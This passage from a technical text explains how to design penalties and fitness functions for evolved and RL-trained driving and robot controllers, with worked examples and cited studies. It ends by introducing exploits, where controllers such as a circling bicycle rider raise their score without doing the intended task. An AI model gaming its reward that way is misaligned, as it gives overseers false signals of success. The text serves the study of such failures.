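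The order doesn't have to be complete. In another of their examples, a car has four ways to deal with an obstacle in its lane:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs up against the obstacle | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: swings out of the lane | no | yes | no |
| d: swings out further | no | yes | no |

The rule against being blocked comes first and path length comes last. The rules about leaving the lane and passing too close are in between, with no priority over each other. This ordering makes path a the worst and puts c ahead of d because c is shorter, but it doesn't rank b against c. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it leaves the choice to whoever builds the planner. If a search has to select one of the two, the designer can add a priority. Path c is best if clearance ranks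 above lane keeping, and b is best if lane keeping ranks higher.

A designer can also combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. The weights apply only within that rank, so no amount of comfort can make up for a collision, which ranks higher. To add a rule later without changing earlier decisions, the designer has to rank it below all the others.

A rulebook that ranks collisions above distance again puts the four cars in the order A, D, B, C. In traffic the problem is worse, because driving always involves some risk. If the top rule measures the probability of a collision, a reduction from one in a million to one in two million outweighs any amount of progress, so the rulebook ranks staying parked above driving. In the obstacle example, the rule against being blocked counts standing still as a violation, but it would prevent standing still only if it ranked above the collision rule,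 which few designers would want.

One solution is to give each goal a threshold, so that a later goal can count once the earlier ones are good enough. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning driver that does this with four goals in strict order: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues object that someone has to tune every threshold by hand and that a strict order cannot give two goals the same importance. Rulebooks can give goals equal importance, but hand-tuning is hard to avoid because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

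### Keeping collisions as a separate objective

The designer can also postpone the decision by giving each car two scores, one for distance and one for collisions. One car dominates another if it scores at least as well on both and better on one. In the example, A dominates the parked car, which covers less distance with the same number of collisions, and B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

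The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II sorts a population into groups by dominance. The first group contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A and B. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the comparison among the rest, which puts C and D in the second group. Selection favours earlier groups and, within a group, candidates whose scores differ most from those of their neighbours. The designer ends up with a set of drivers, from cautious to reckless, and chooses one after seeing how many more collisions come with each extra kilometre.

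If the population contains no driver like A, then B and the parked car both belong to the first group. Both survive, whereas under a very large deduction the parked car would displace B. Keeping B matters because a better driver might descend from it. However, part of the search also goes to drivers that nobody would use, such as one that covers slightly more distance than B with 20 collisions. Runarsson and Yao doubt that treating constraints as a separate objective makes the problem any easier, since the search still has to balance them against the original objective.

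### Letting the search adjust the deduction

If the designer can say how many collisions are acceptable but not what k should be, the search can find k itself. The technique derives from the Lagrange multiplier method, which Deb lists among the classical ways of handling constraints. The score is the same as with a fixed deduction, but with a multiplier λ in place of k:

score = distance − λ · collisions

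After each round the search compares the number of collisions n of its best car with the limit c and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (n − c))

If the best car collides more often than the limit allows, the collision penalty rises in the next round, and if it collides less often, the penalty falls. The constant η sets the size of the adjustment.

With the four cars, a limit of zero, η = 1 and an initial λ of 0.5, the method runs as follows.

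| Round | λ | A | B | C | D | Best car | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0 | B | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 0 | B | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | A | 2.5 |

The multiplier stops just above the threshold of 2, which nobody had to know in advance, and the parked car remains last.

If the limit is 0.2 collisions per trial instead, λ never settles. It falls by 0.2 whenever A is best and rises by 0.8 whenever B is, so it stays near 2 and B is best in about one round out of five. The average over the rounds is 0.2 collisions, which meets the limit, but no car in the population has that rate. A designer who stops the search at an arbitrary moment could end up with B, so they should check the chosen controller against the limit.

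The method can still end with a parked car. If the search has not yet found a driver like A, λ rises as long as the best-scoring car collides, and once λ passes 10, the parked car scores highest. With a collision limit of zero, λ then stays where it is, because the parked car never collides. With a limit slightly above zero, λ gradually falls, and B can outscore the parked car again.

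## Choosing how long a penalty lasts

Whether a penalty of a given size deters a violation depends on how long it applies. A designer can deduct points once per violation, or at every step until the violation ends. Ending the trial is harsher, because the controller loses all the points it could still have earned. The designer can also change the penalty during the search, for example by deducting more points for a collision in generation 200 than in generation 1.

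### Once per event or for as long as it lasts

Suppose a racing driver can save three seconds at a bend by cutting across the grass for one second. The designer adds penalty seconds to the lap time, and the lowest total wins. A penalty for every second off the track has to exceed three seconds per second to deter the cut. A single penalty of more than three seconds also deters it, but a car already on the grass then gets no further penalty for staying there. The table shows how many seconds a driver gains or loses from each of three cuts under four penalties.

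| Cut | Time off track | Time saved | 2 s per second | 4 s per second | 4 s once | 1 s once plus 3 s per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a kerb | 0.2 s | 1 s | +0.6 | +0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Across the grass | 1 s | 3 s | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Across a whole hairpin | 3 s | 8 s | +2 | −4 | +4 | −2 |

The longest cut is still worthwhile under the one-time penalty of 4 seconds, and the shortest is still worthwhile under the penalty of 4 seconds per second. Combining a small one-time penalty with a per-second penalty deters all three cuts.

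A one-time penalty also requires a definition of one event. A car that bounces along a wall may touch it five times in a second, which could count as one collision or five. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts an unbroken collision once in its CARLA reward. It deducts 20 points or half of the car's total so far, whichever is smaller. A car with 100 points loses 20, one with 10 loses 5, and one with none loses nothing. A car that makes some progress before crashing therefore still outscores a parked car, but the cap also makes the penalty small for collisions at the start of a trial.

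A penalty applied at every step adds up faster when the simulator takes more steps per second. Ten points per step comes to 100 points per second at ten steps per second and 200 at twenty, so a designer who changes the step length also changes the penalty. It is safer to set the penalty per second and multiply it by the step length in seconds to get the penalty for each step.

### Off-track time in TORCS

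TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, makes time off the track easy to measure. *Ahura*, by Bonyadi, Michalewicz and colleagues, describes the extended version for automatic drivers, which sends the controller new sensor readings every 22 milliseconds. One reading gives the car's position across the track, from −1 at the right edge to 1 at the left. Any value outside that range means the car has left the track, so a fitness function can count these readings, about 45 for each second off the track.

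Cardamone, Loiacono and Lanzi (2009) included time outside the track in the fitness function for their TORCS drivers. They separately evolved neural networks for driving fast and reliably on many tracks and for overtaking without collisions, then combined them in one controller.

The right penalty for each reading off the track depends on the car's speed. If the score is the distance covered in metres minus c points for every reading off the track, the three seconds saved by the cut across the grass add 150 points at 50 m/s. The cut produces about 45 readings off the track, so c has to exceed 3.3 to deter it. With c = 1, the driver still gains about 105 points. At 20 m/s the cut saves only 60 metres, so c only has to exceed 1.3. A penalty that keeps the slow drivers of the early generations on the track may therefore be too small for their faster descendants.

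Bonyadi and colleagues tuned their own TORCS driver for speed and low damage. The simulator keeps a running damage total for each car, from 0 to 10,000. This total is useful for penalising collisions, but it is a poor substitute for off-track time, because a car can cross the grass without hitting anything.

### Penalties in the game's own rules

Some racing games penalise cutting corners by adding seconds to the driver's time or slowing the car down for a while. If the fitness function uses the official race time, it already includes these penalties, and adding another would punish the same offence twice. Knox and colleagues list such redundancy among the warning signs in a reward function. Their example is a car that loses points for both collisions and repair costs, even though collisions cause some of the repairs.

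Whether the fitness function should add its own penalty to the game's depends on the objective. If the game adds two seconds for a shortcut that saves three, a driver evolved to win under the game's rules should take it. A designer who wants clean racing has to add more than one second, so that the two penalties together exceed the time saved.

Games sometimes delay a penalty, for example until the finish. A driver whose trial stops after one lap of a five-lap race would then never receive the time penalty. The designer can prevent this by applying all outstanding penalties when the trial ends. The same problem arises when a controller searches ahead during play, because a ten-step plan may end before the game slows the car down. The evaluation function then has to deduct pending penalties from the value of the position.

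### What ending a trial costs

A designer who penalises behaviour by ending the trial still sets the size of the penalty indirectly, because the amount the controller loses depends on the other terms, on the length of the trial and, in reinforcement learning, on the discount factor.

A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. If a car earns 1 point per step and would otherwise drive on indefinitely, ending the trial costs it

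1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The loss from a crash is 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99 and only 10 at 0.9. An evolutionary search usually adds up the rewards without a discount, so the loss equals the number of steps left. The table gives the loss in a trial of 1,000 steps, valued at the moment of the crash.

| Discount factor | Crash at step 100 | Crash at step 900 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 900 | 100 |
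| 0.99 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Without a discount, the early crash loses nine times as many points as the late one, although either would hurt a pedestrian equally. A driver with ten steps left can lose at most 10 points by crashing, so it risks very little by racing recklessly for the finish line. With strong discounting, the loss hardly depends on timing but is always small, so any manoeuvre that earns more than 10 extra points before ending in a crash would still increase the driver's score. A fixed deduction on top of termination sets a minimum penalty for crashing in both cases.

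Ending a trial when the car crashes can also encourage crashing. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points per step, to make it hurry, and 5 points for a crash that ends the trial. If it can't find its destination, driving for N more steps loses 0.1 · N points, so crashing immediately scores better when more than 50 steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to about 69 steps. With a factor of 0.9, crashing always scores worse, because the future step penalties add up to at most 1 point.

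*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving in unfamiliar CARLA towns, uses penalties of different durations. A car loses 20 points for each step off the road and 500 for a collision, so 25 steps off the road lose it as many points as a collision. The trial ends after a collision or persistent off-road driving. Based on these two deductions alone, a car that could not get back to the road would do better to hit something than to spend another 26 steps off the road. Ending the trial after persistent off-road driving limits that incentive, but it also limits how many points the car can lose by staying off the road.

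One remedy is to make sure that no step has a negative reward, for instance by adding a constant to every step's reward. Ending a trial early then can't raise its total score. But the constant also rewards a car for staying in the trial, and a car that reaches its destination early receives it for fewer steps. Unless arrival carries a bonus large enough to make up for this, the search may favour controllers that take longer than necessary to arrive.

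### How trial length changes a penalty

Lengthening trials increases the penalty from termination but doesn't change a fixed deduction. If trials grow from 1,000 steps to 2,000, the undiscounted loss from a crash at step 100 rises from 900 to 1,900 points, while a deduction of 500 points stays the same. A designer who starts with short trials to save computing time and later lengthens them therefore also changes the balance between progress and safety.

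Short trials can also miss rare violations. A driver that crashes at random, on average once every 2,000 steps, will complete a 500-step trial without crashing 78% of the time, but a 5,000-step trial only 8% of the time. Long trials take more computing time, but termination saves some of it because the simulator stops running cars that are stuck against a wall.

Reinforcement learning needs to treat running out of time differently from crashing. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* bases each trial's time limit on a minimum speed of 5 m/s, which allows 2,000 steps of 0.05 seconds for a 500-metre route. When the limit ends a trial, the algorithm still estimates the reward the car would have earned afterwards. If it used zero instead, it would learn to rate the last moments before the limit as badly as the last moments before a crash, even for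 a car that was driving well. An evolutionary search that compares only total scores doesn't make such estimates.

### Termination combined with lasting reductions

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a driving reward almost entirely from progress and the two ways of losing it. Their controllers learned by reinforcement learning and received the simulator's own data about the surroundings instead of camera images. The reward at each step is

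r = RC · (p₁ · p₂ · …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car stays within a particular limit and lower when it doesn't. T is a small deduction at the end of the trial.

In CARLA, six violations end the trial: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing almost still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. A car that collides after 30% of the route loses 1 point and can no longer earn the 70 points for the rest of the route. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small because a large deduction would penalise an untrained controller for starting to drive.

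The factors cover lesser violations, which the car may have to commit to avoid a collision.

| Violation | Factor p | How long it applies in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 | one step |
| Distance from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the marking | one step |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | one step |
| Predicted collision within a second | 0.5 | 500 steps |
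| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | between 0.5 and 0.92, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds | 500 steps |

The two long durations solve a problem with multiplying progress by a penalty factor. A car that brakes violently to a standstill covers no distance while it stands, so a factor applied only then has no effect. A factor that lasts 500 steps (50 seconds in training) also reduces the progress the car makes afterwards. The finished controller averaged 16.4 km/h in tests. At that speed a car covers about 228 metres in 50 seconds, or 23% of a one-kilometre training route, so it loses about 11 points for a single near miss. It would lose about 0.02 points if the reduction lasted one step.

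Like the single penalty for cutting corners, a lasting reduction in rewards doesn't penalise repeats. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the factors that reduce rewards for near misses and discomfort apply until the end of the trial. Once a near miss has halved a car's rewards, the next near miss doesn't reduce them further.

nuPlan also showed how trial length can defeat termination. Its trials always last 15 seconds, even if the car completes the route sooner. A car that has finished has no more progress to earn and so nothing to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that their controllers drove aggressively and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They reduced the ordinary reward to 40% and added 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps that the car survived. A crash after ten seconds then costs at least 20 points. The bonus would pay a car 60 points for standing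 still throughout, about as much as it would get for completing the route in five seconds and then crashing. But nuPlan starts the car at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot simply stay parked.

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward in CARLA with that of Roach, an earlier controller whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. They trained controllers on each reward with two mini-batch sizes (the number of samples used for each update). With 256 samples, the older reward led to a driving score of 34 out of 100 and the new one to 21. With 1,024 samples, the older reward led to a score of 2 and the new one to 38. Larger batches allow training on many computers at once, and after 300 million samples the new reward produced a score of 64. The best hand-written driver in the comparison scored 73, using information about upcoming hazards that no sensor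 would provide.

These results support the reward as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from termination or from the lasting reductions, because the older reward differs from it in nearly every term.

Whether a collision should end the trial may also depend on who caused it. In CARLA, one of the controller's two main failures is being hit from behind by cars that run red lights. CARLA counts these as the controller's own collisions. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues do not end the trial if the car was standing still when another vehicle hit it.

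### Ending a trial with a probability

Between a one-step reduction and full termination lies the method of Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations". They used reinforcement learning to teach a four-legged robot, Solo-12, to walk and climb without overloading its motors. Any violation ends the robot's future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

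δ = max over all limits of [pmax · min(1, c / cmax)]

Here c is how far the robot exceeds a limit, cmax is a running average of the largest excess in recent data, and pmax is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. The simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. On average, this gives the same result as cutting off those rewards at random with probability δ.

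The motors of Solo-12 should not exceed a torque of 3 newton-metres. If one reaches 3.5 when the largest recent excess is 1, and pmax is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of the reward it could still collect. After 20 such steps in a row, only 7% of that reward is left. The penalty therefore depends on both how severe a violation is and how long it lasts, and a robot that is violating the limit can still gain reward by recovering.

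The next table compares this duration with the others. It lists the points lost by a car that earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps but leaves the track for a while.

| Penalty | 20 steps off track, from step 101 | 40 steps off track, from step 101 | 20 steps off track, from step 901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points once | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.5 points per step | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Termination | 900 | 900 | 100 |
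| δ = 0.02 at each step off track | 296 | 490 | 30 |

Chane-Sane and colleagues set pmax to 1 for limits that the robot must never break, such as not hitting the ground with its knees or body. For the other limits, including torque, they raised pmax from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, robots trained this way earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Robots trained with a more complicated method for learning under constraints averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Robots earned no reward when trained with future rewards ending at any violation, or with pmax at 1 for every limit.

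Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that these failures happen because the reward has more than 60 limits, and the robot always breaks at least one of them at the start of training. If any violation removes all reward, every early controller scores zero, which is the bootstrap problem again. A driver that can't yet stay on the road for a second would have the same problem.

An evolutionary search can use this method by giving each trial a weight that starts at 1. At every step, the program multiplies the weight by 1 − δ and adds the weighted reward to the score. As with any multiplying penalty, the rewards must not be negative. A fixed cmax suits evolution better than the running average, which would give the same driving different scores in different generations.

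### Penalties that grow during the search

The rise of pmax from 0.05 to 0.25 follows an old idea in evolutionary computation. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Penalty Functions to Solve Nonlinear Constrained Optimization* (Joines and Houck, 1994) made the penalty a function of the generation number, so that early generations can explore solutions that violate the constraints and later ones are under increasing pressure to satisfy them. Joines and Houck tested this on four mathematical problems. They took the idea partly from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts changes for the worse less often as it proceeds. Coello Coello's (2002) survey of constraint handling also covers dynamic and annealing penalties. The multiplier λ described earlier responds to the number of collisions, whereas a generation-based penalty rises on schedule whether or not the driving has improved.

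Among the cars from the previous section, A, which drove 8 km without a collision, outscores B, which drove 10 km with one, once the deduction per collision passes 2 points. The parked car outscores B once the deduction passes 10. If the deduction is a tenth of the generation number, these changes come after generations 20 and 100. This schedule works well if the search finds a driver like A before generation 100. Otherwise the population may stop driving. A slower schedule gives the search more time, but the population may meanwhile fill with drivers that depend on scraping walls, leaving few alternatives when the penalty becomes large. The designer has to guess how fast to raise the penalty. *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints* remarks that there are no guidelines for designing penalty functions.

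Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the controller's driving improves, until it reflects the real harm. This is their answer to the objection that a realistic collision penalty teaches a poor driver to stay parked. Of nine published reward functions they could check, seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a drive than for staying parked.

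A simple calculation shows how far the weight could rise at each stage. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses k points per collision and has one collision every D kilometres on average, its mean score per kilometre is

1 − k / D

Driving therefore scores higher than parking only if k is less than D. A beginner that crashes every 5 km gains from driving only if the deduction is below 5, while a driver that crashes every 10,000 km still gains at a deduction of 9,000. A designer could keep k at, say, half the measured distance between collisions until k reaches its final value.

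That distance becomes harder to measure as the driving improves. To estimate D for a driver that crashes every 10,000 km, the search has to simulate many times that distance, and a lucky run without collisions would raise k too far. The search may also run out of time while the weight is still low, producing a controller tuned to too small a collision penalty. Knox and colleagues' argument that the temporary weights do no lasting harm applies only once the weight has reached its true value.

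Changing the penalty also makes scores from different generations incomparable. The best score may fall from one generation to the next only because the penalty has risen, and a reckless controller from generation 10 may hold the highest score because the penalty was smaller then. Before choosing a controller, the designer should rescore all the candidates with the final penalty.

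## Helping a search that finds no signal

A penalty that starts low and rises later helps only if the early controllers differ in score, but often they all score the same. Suppose a driver scores 1 for reaching a parking space at the far end of a car park and 0 otherwise, and one random controller in 10,000 gets there. A first generation of 200 then has a 2% chance of containing a controller that scores. Until one appears, the search does no better than drawing controllers at random, and it takes about 35 generations to have an even chance of a first success.

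A search that finds no signal faces the bootstrap problem, which Nelson and colleagues say led most researchers in the field to dismiss pure outcome scoring for years.

The obvious remedy is to give partial credit, for instance for how close the car ends up to the parking space. Nearly every controller then gets a different score, but these differences may lead the search away from the goal, a problem known as deception.

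### Deception in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) simulated a robot that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. It could sense the distance to the walls in six directions and roughly where the goal lay. Its fitness was a constant minus its distance from the goal when time ran out.

This score would work well in an open field, but the maze had several dead ends that led towards the goal and stopped just short of it. A robot stuck in one of them could score higher than a robot partway along the real route, which at first led away from the goal. Selection therefore favoured the stuck robots, and their slightly altered offspring mostly got stuck too.

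In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the usefulness of scoring robots by their distance from the goal depended on where the walls were. On the harder of two maps, only 3 of 40 runs with the distance score produced a robot that reached the goal within 250,000 trials. When parents were chosen at random, 4 of 40 runs succeeded, so the score was no better than having none. On the easier map, all 40 runs with the distance score succeeded, compared with 21 with random parents.

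### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a form of partial credit that provably leaves the best controller unchanged. An experiment with a simulated bicycle showed why it is needed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and then to ride to a goal. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they first rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

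Riding in circles can earn more points than riding straight to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of approach earns 1 point. On a circle of 30 metres radius, the rider gets about 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and loses no points while riding away on the other half. After 17 laps it has more points than a rider who went straight to the goal, and it can keep earning more.

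Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. In their method the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ then increases by

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and F is simply the change in potential. The rider gains 60 points on one half of the lap and loses 60 on the other, so a loop earns nothing.

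Discounting complicates this claim. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still carry positive shaping rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, a car parked 100 metres from the goal has a potential of −100 and earns 0.99 · (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. If it stays there for ever, its discounted total is 100. A car that drives to the goal collects the same discounted total from shaping, so parking gives no advantage.

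This formula can lose that protection in an evolutionary search, which usually adds up rewards without a discount. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the parked car would collect 1,000 points, while a car that drove to the goal at a metre per step and ended its trial there would collect about 150. If the total is undiscounted, γ in the formula has to be 1.

### Why evolution gets no help from it

With γ at 1, the additions over a trial of n steps are

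[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the end and start potentials remain in the sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the discounted version, in which the end potential is multiplied by γⁿ.

The end potential can still change which controller is best. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 points but leaves the car 10 metres further from its destination when time runs out. With distance as the potential, the search would favour skipping the delivery. The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every trial. The total addition is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every controller that starts in the same state.

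The table shows four drivers that start 100 metres from a goal worth 10 points, with minus the distance as the potential.

| Where the trial ends | No shaping | Shaping, end potential kept | Shaping, end potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m from the goal | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 m away, on the right road | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 m away, in a dead end | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| At the goal | 10 | 110 | 110 |

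In the last column, the three unsuccessful drivers are tied again, so a search that uses only total scores still has no basis for choosing among them. Proportional selection does slightly worse than before, because adding a constant to every score makes it less likely to select the best driver. If each controller starts from its own random position, the amount added also varies by chance.

Keeping the end potential gives the drivers different scores, but it amounts to scoring the final distance, which is the maze robot's fitness function. This ranks the driver in the dead end second.

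*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same limit in reinforcement learning. When the end potential is zero, every trial that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. The paper's method gives up the guarantee so that the shaping keeps steering the agent towards the goal.

Potential-based shaping speeds up many reinforcement learning algorithms because they learn from single steps. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Shaping therefore works like a first guess at how good each state is. An evolutionary search that stores no such values cannot use that guess.

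A potential helps more when the search runs during play. The search's plans all start from the current state and usually stop before the game ends, so the potential of a plan's last state still affects the plan's score. Adding that potential is the same as valuing an unfinished position, as in the waypoint game.

### Making the task easier first

A search that uses only totals needs a task on which some early controllers do better than others. Starting with an easier task can provide this. Suppose a course has five obstacles, a random controller has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each, and only finishing counts. About one controller in 100,000 finishes. If the first stage has only one obstacle, about 20 of 200 controllers succeed and become parents. If one in ten of their 200 offspring also gets past a second obstacle, about 20 succeed again in the next stage.

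A fitness function that scores distance along the course would have much the same effect without stages. Staging matters more when there is no natural measure of partial success, or when rewarding partial success would mislead the search.

The designer can gradually make either the fitness function or the environment more demanding. Nelson and colleagues think that making the environment harder constrains the solution less than making the fitness function harder, but they found relatively little work that does this. In their main example, the peg-collecting robot, they could not tell how much the choice of environments had shaped the result.

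A designer can also tighten the limits on a controller gradually. Chane-Sane and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a robot that learned to walk when most of its penalties rose during training, but not when it faced the full penalty for every limit from the start. Full penalties can therefore be too strict for an untrained controller, although constant, milder penalties might have worked as well as gradually rising ones.

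Researchers still use staging for the bicycle problem that Randløv and Alstrøm studied. In 2026, Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues published a controller that keeps a simulated bicycle upright and follows a path. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a curriculum, the field's term for staged tasks.

The first stage can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the first track has only left-hand bends, a controller that always steers left will do well, and its descendants will have to lose the habit. Lehman and Stanley object that the designer has to know the steps to a solution beforehand, which may be impossible for an ambitious task.

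### Auxiliary objectives

An auxiliary objective lets the search rank early controllers while they all still score zero on the real one. In the car park, it might be the distance driven without touching anything. The designer can add it to the score at first and remove it once a few controllers reach the parking space. Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest using a tailored function until controllers show some detectable ability, then scoring them only on success or failure in competition with each other.

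If an auxiliary objective is added to the original one, the designer must again choose weights. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, instead keep the two separate in a multi-objective search, so that a controller can survive by doing well on either. At the end, the designer chooses among the surviving controllers by the original objective alone. In three case studies, on maze navigation, flocking and a task that robots could only do together, they report that this overcame the bootstrap problem and reduced the risk of settling early in a local optimum.

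An extra objective doesn't always help. Lehman and Stanley cite work in which splitting one objective into several made some problems easier and others harder. A driver that circles the empty end of the car park scores very well on distance driven without contact, so a multi-objective search will keep it.

### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley's own solution to the maze was to ignore the goal during selection. Their method, novelty search, rewards a controller for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, which in the maze was the robot's final position. The novelty of a controller x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

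ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The neighbours μ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they appeared. With k = 2, a robot's score is its mean distance from its two nearest neighbours. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1 and 2 units from them, scores 1.5. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, 20 and 30 units away, scores 25, even if it is further from the goal. As the dead ends fill up, a robot can score well only by going somewhere else. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

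In Lehman and Stanley's experiments on the hard map, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the distance score succeeded in 3. Both always succeeded on the easier map, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for the distance score.

| Condition | Result of novelty search |
|---|---|
| Final position | 39 of 40 runs succeeded, after 35,109 trials on average |
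| Same, with the archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40, after 38,324 trials on average |
| Position recorded 200 times during the trial | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position on a coarse 4 × 4 grid | 117,107 trials on average |
| Final distance from the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Final position, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |

The last row is relevant to games with open terrain. Without the outer walls, a robot could always reach a new place by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. The distance score did no better there, with 2 successes in 100.

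### Keeping many kinds of controller

Novelty search scores a good driver and a bad one the same if their behaviour is equally unusual. Quality-diversity methods search for controllers that behave differently from each other and also perform well for their type of behaviour. In the earliest of these methods, novelty search with local competition, a controller competes on fitness only with others that behave similarly.

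MAP-Elites, the best-known of these methods, divides the possible behaviours into a grid. For a racing driver, one side of the grid might be average speed and the other the share of time spent braking. With ten intervals on each side there are 100 cells, and each holds the best driver found so far with that behaviour. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a driver from a filled cell.
2. It mutates a copy.
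3. It runs a trial and records the copy's fitness and behaviour.
4. It puts the copy in the matching cell if the cell is empty or the present occupant has a lower fitness.

A slow driver that brakes a lot competes only with others like it, so a faster driver can't displace it. It therefore remains available in case a good racing style can evolve from it. NSGA-II, by contrast, tends to discard a driver that is worse on every objective, however unusual its behaviour.

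*DEI* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated memory. One axis of its grid combines a program's length with how long it survives, and the other is the share of memory it touches. The fitness that decides which program gets a cell changes between iterations. The paper therefore tests the final programs against a fixed set of human-written opponents that the search never used.

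### Whether the designer's assumptions come back

All these methods need task-specific choices, which outcome scoring was supposed to avoid. Nelson and colleagues object that staged fitness functions require the designer to supply both parts of the solution and the route to it, with no guarantee that anyone can do this for a hard task. The objection also applies to novelty search. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty has to fit the domain, and final position suits a maze particularly well because the goal is also a position.

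Part of their answer is that the description of behaviour doesn't have to be precise. Novelty search still solved the hard map with 200 recorded positions and with a grid of only 16 squares. But it mostly failed when they described behaviour by distance from the goal, which treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same. A designer can leave out a lot of detail as long as the description separates the steps that lead to a solution.

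The review *Beyond black-box optimization* distinguishes "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which only assist the search. A wrong assumption does less damage in a process helper than in a goal refiner. If the designer selects the final controller by the intended outcome alone, a poor first stage or a badly chosen grid can waste trials and cause the search to miss better controllers, but it can't make a worse controller rank above a better one. That can happen if extra points added to help the search stay in the final score.

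An aid to the search can sometimes leave the controller almost entirely free in how it solves the task. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (O'Connor et al., 2025) places waypoints around a racing circuit to track progress, but a controller doesn't have to hit them exactly. It is rewarded for completing the track and for its time. The path through the waypoints is slower than the best line, so a controller that followed it exactly would score lower than one that found a faster route.

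## How controllers score well without doing what was meant

A fitness function can rank the whole first generation correctly and still put the wrong controller first at the end of the search. Early controllers differ mainly in how badly they drive or play, but hundreds of generations later the top-scoring controller may earn its points by something other than driving or playing well. Behaviour that raises the score while failing the intended objective is called an exploit. Examples are the bicycle rider that circled near its starting point and the CARLA entries that scored higher by stopping early.

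The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure becomes less reliable once people start using it as a target. A search can have this effect simply by trying many controllers. Suppose one random controller in 100,000 scores more through an exploit than a good driver can without one. A designer who watches 50 random controllers has a 0.05% chance of seeing the exploit, so the function looks sound. If trials are independent, a search of 40,000 trials has a 33% chance of finding it, and a search of 400,000 has a 98% chance. Selection may find the exploit sooner, because it also breeds from controllers that use a weak version of it.

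### A proxy that comes apart from the goal

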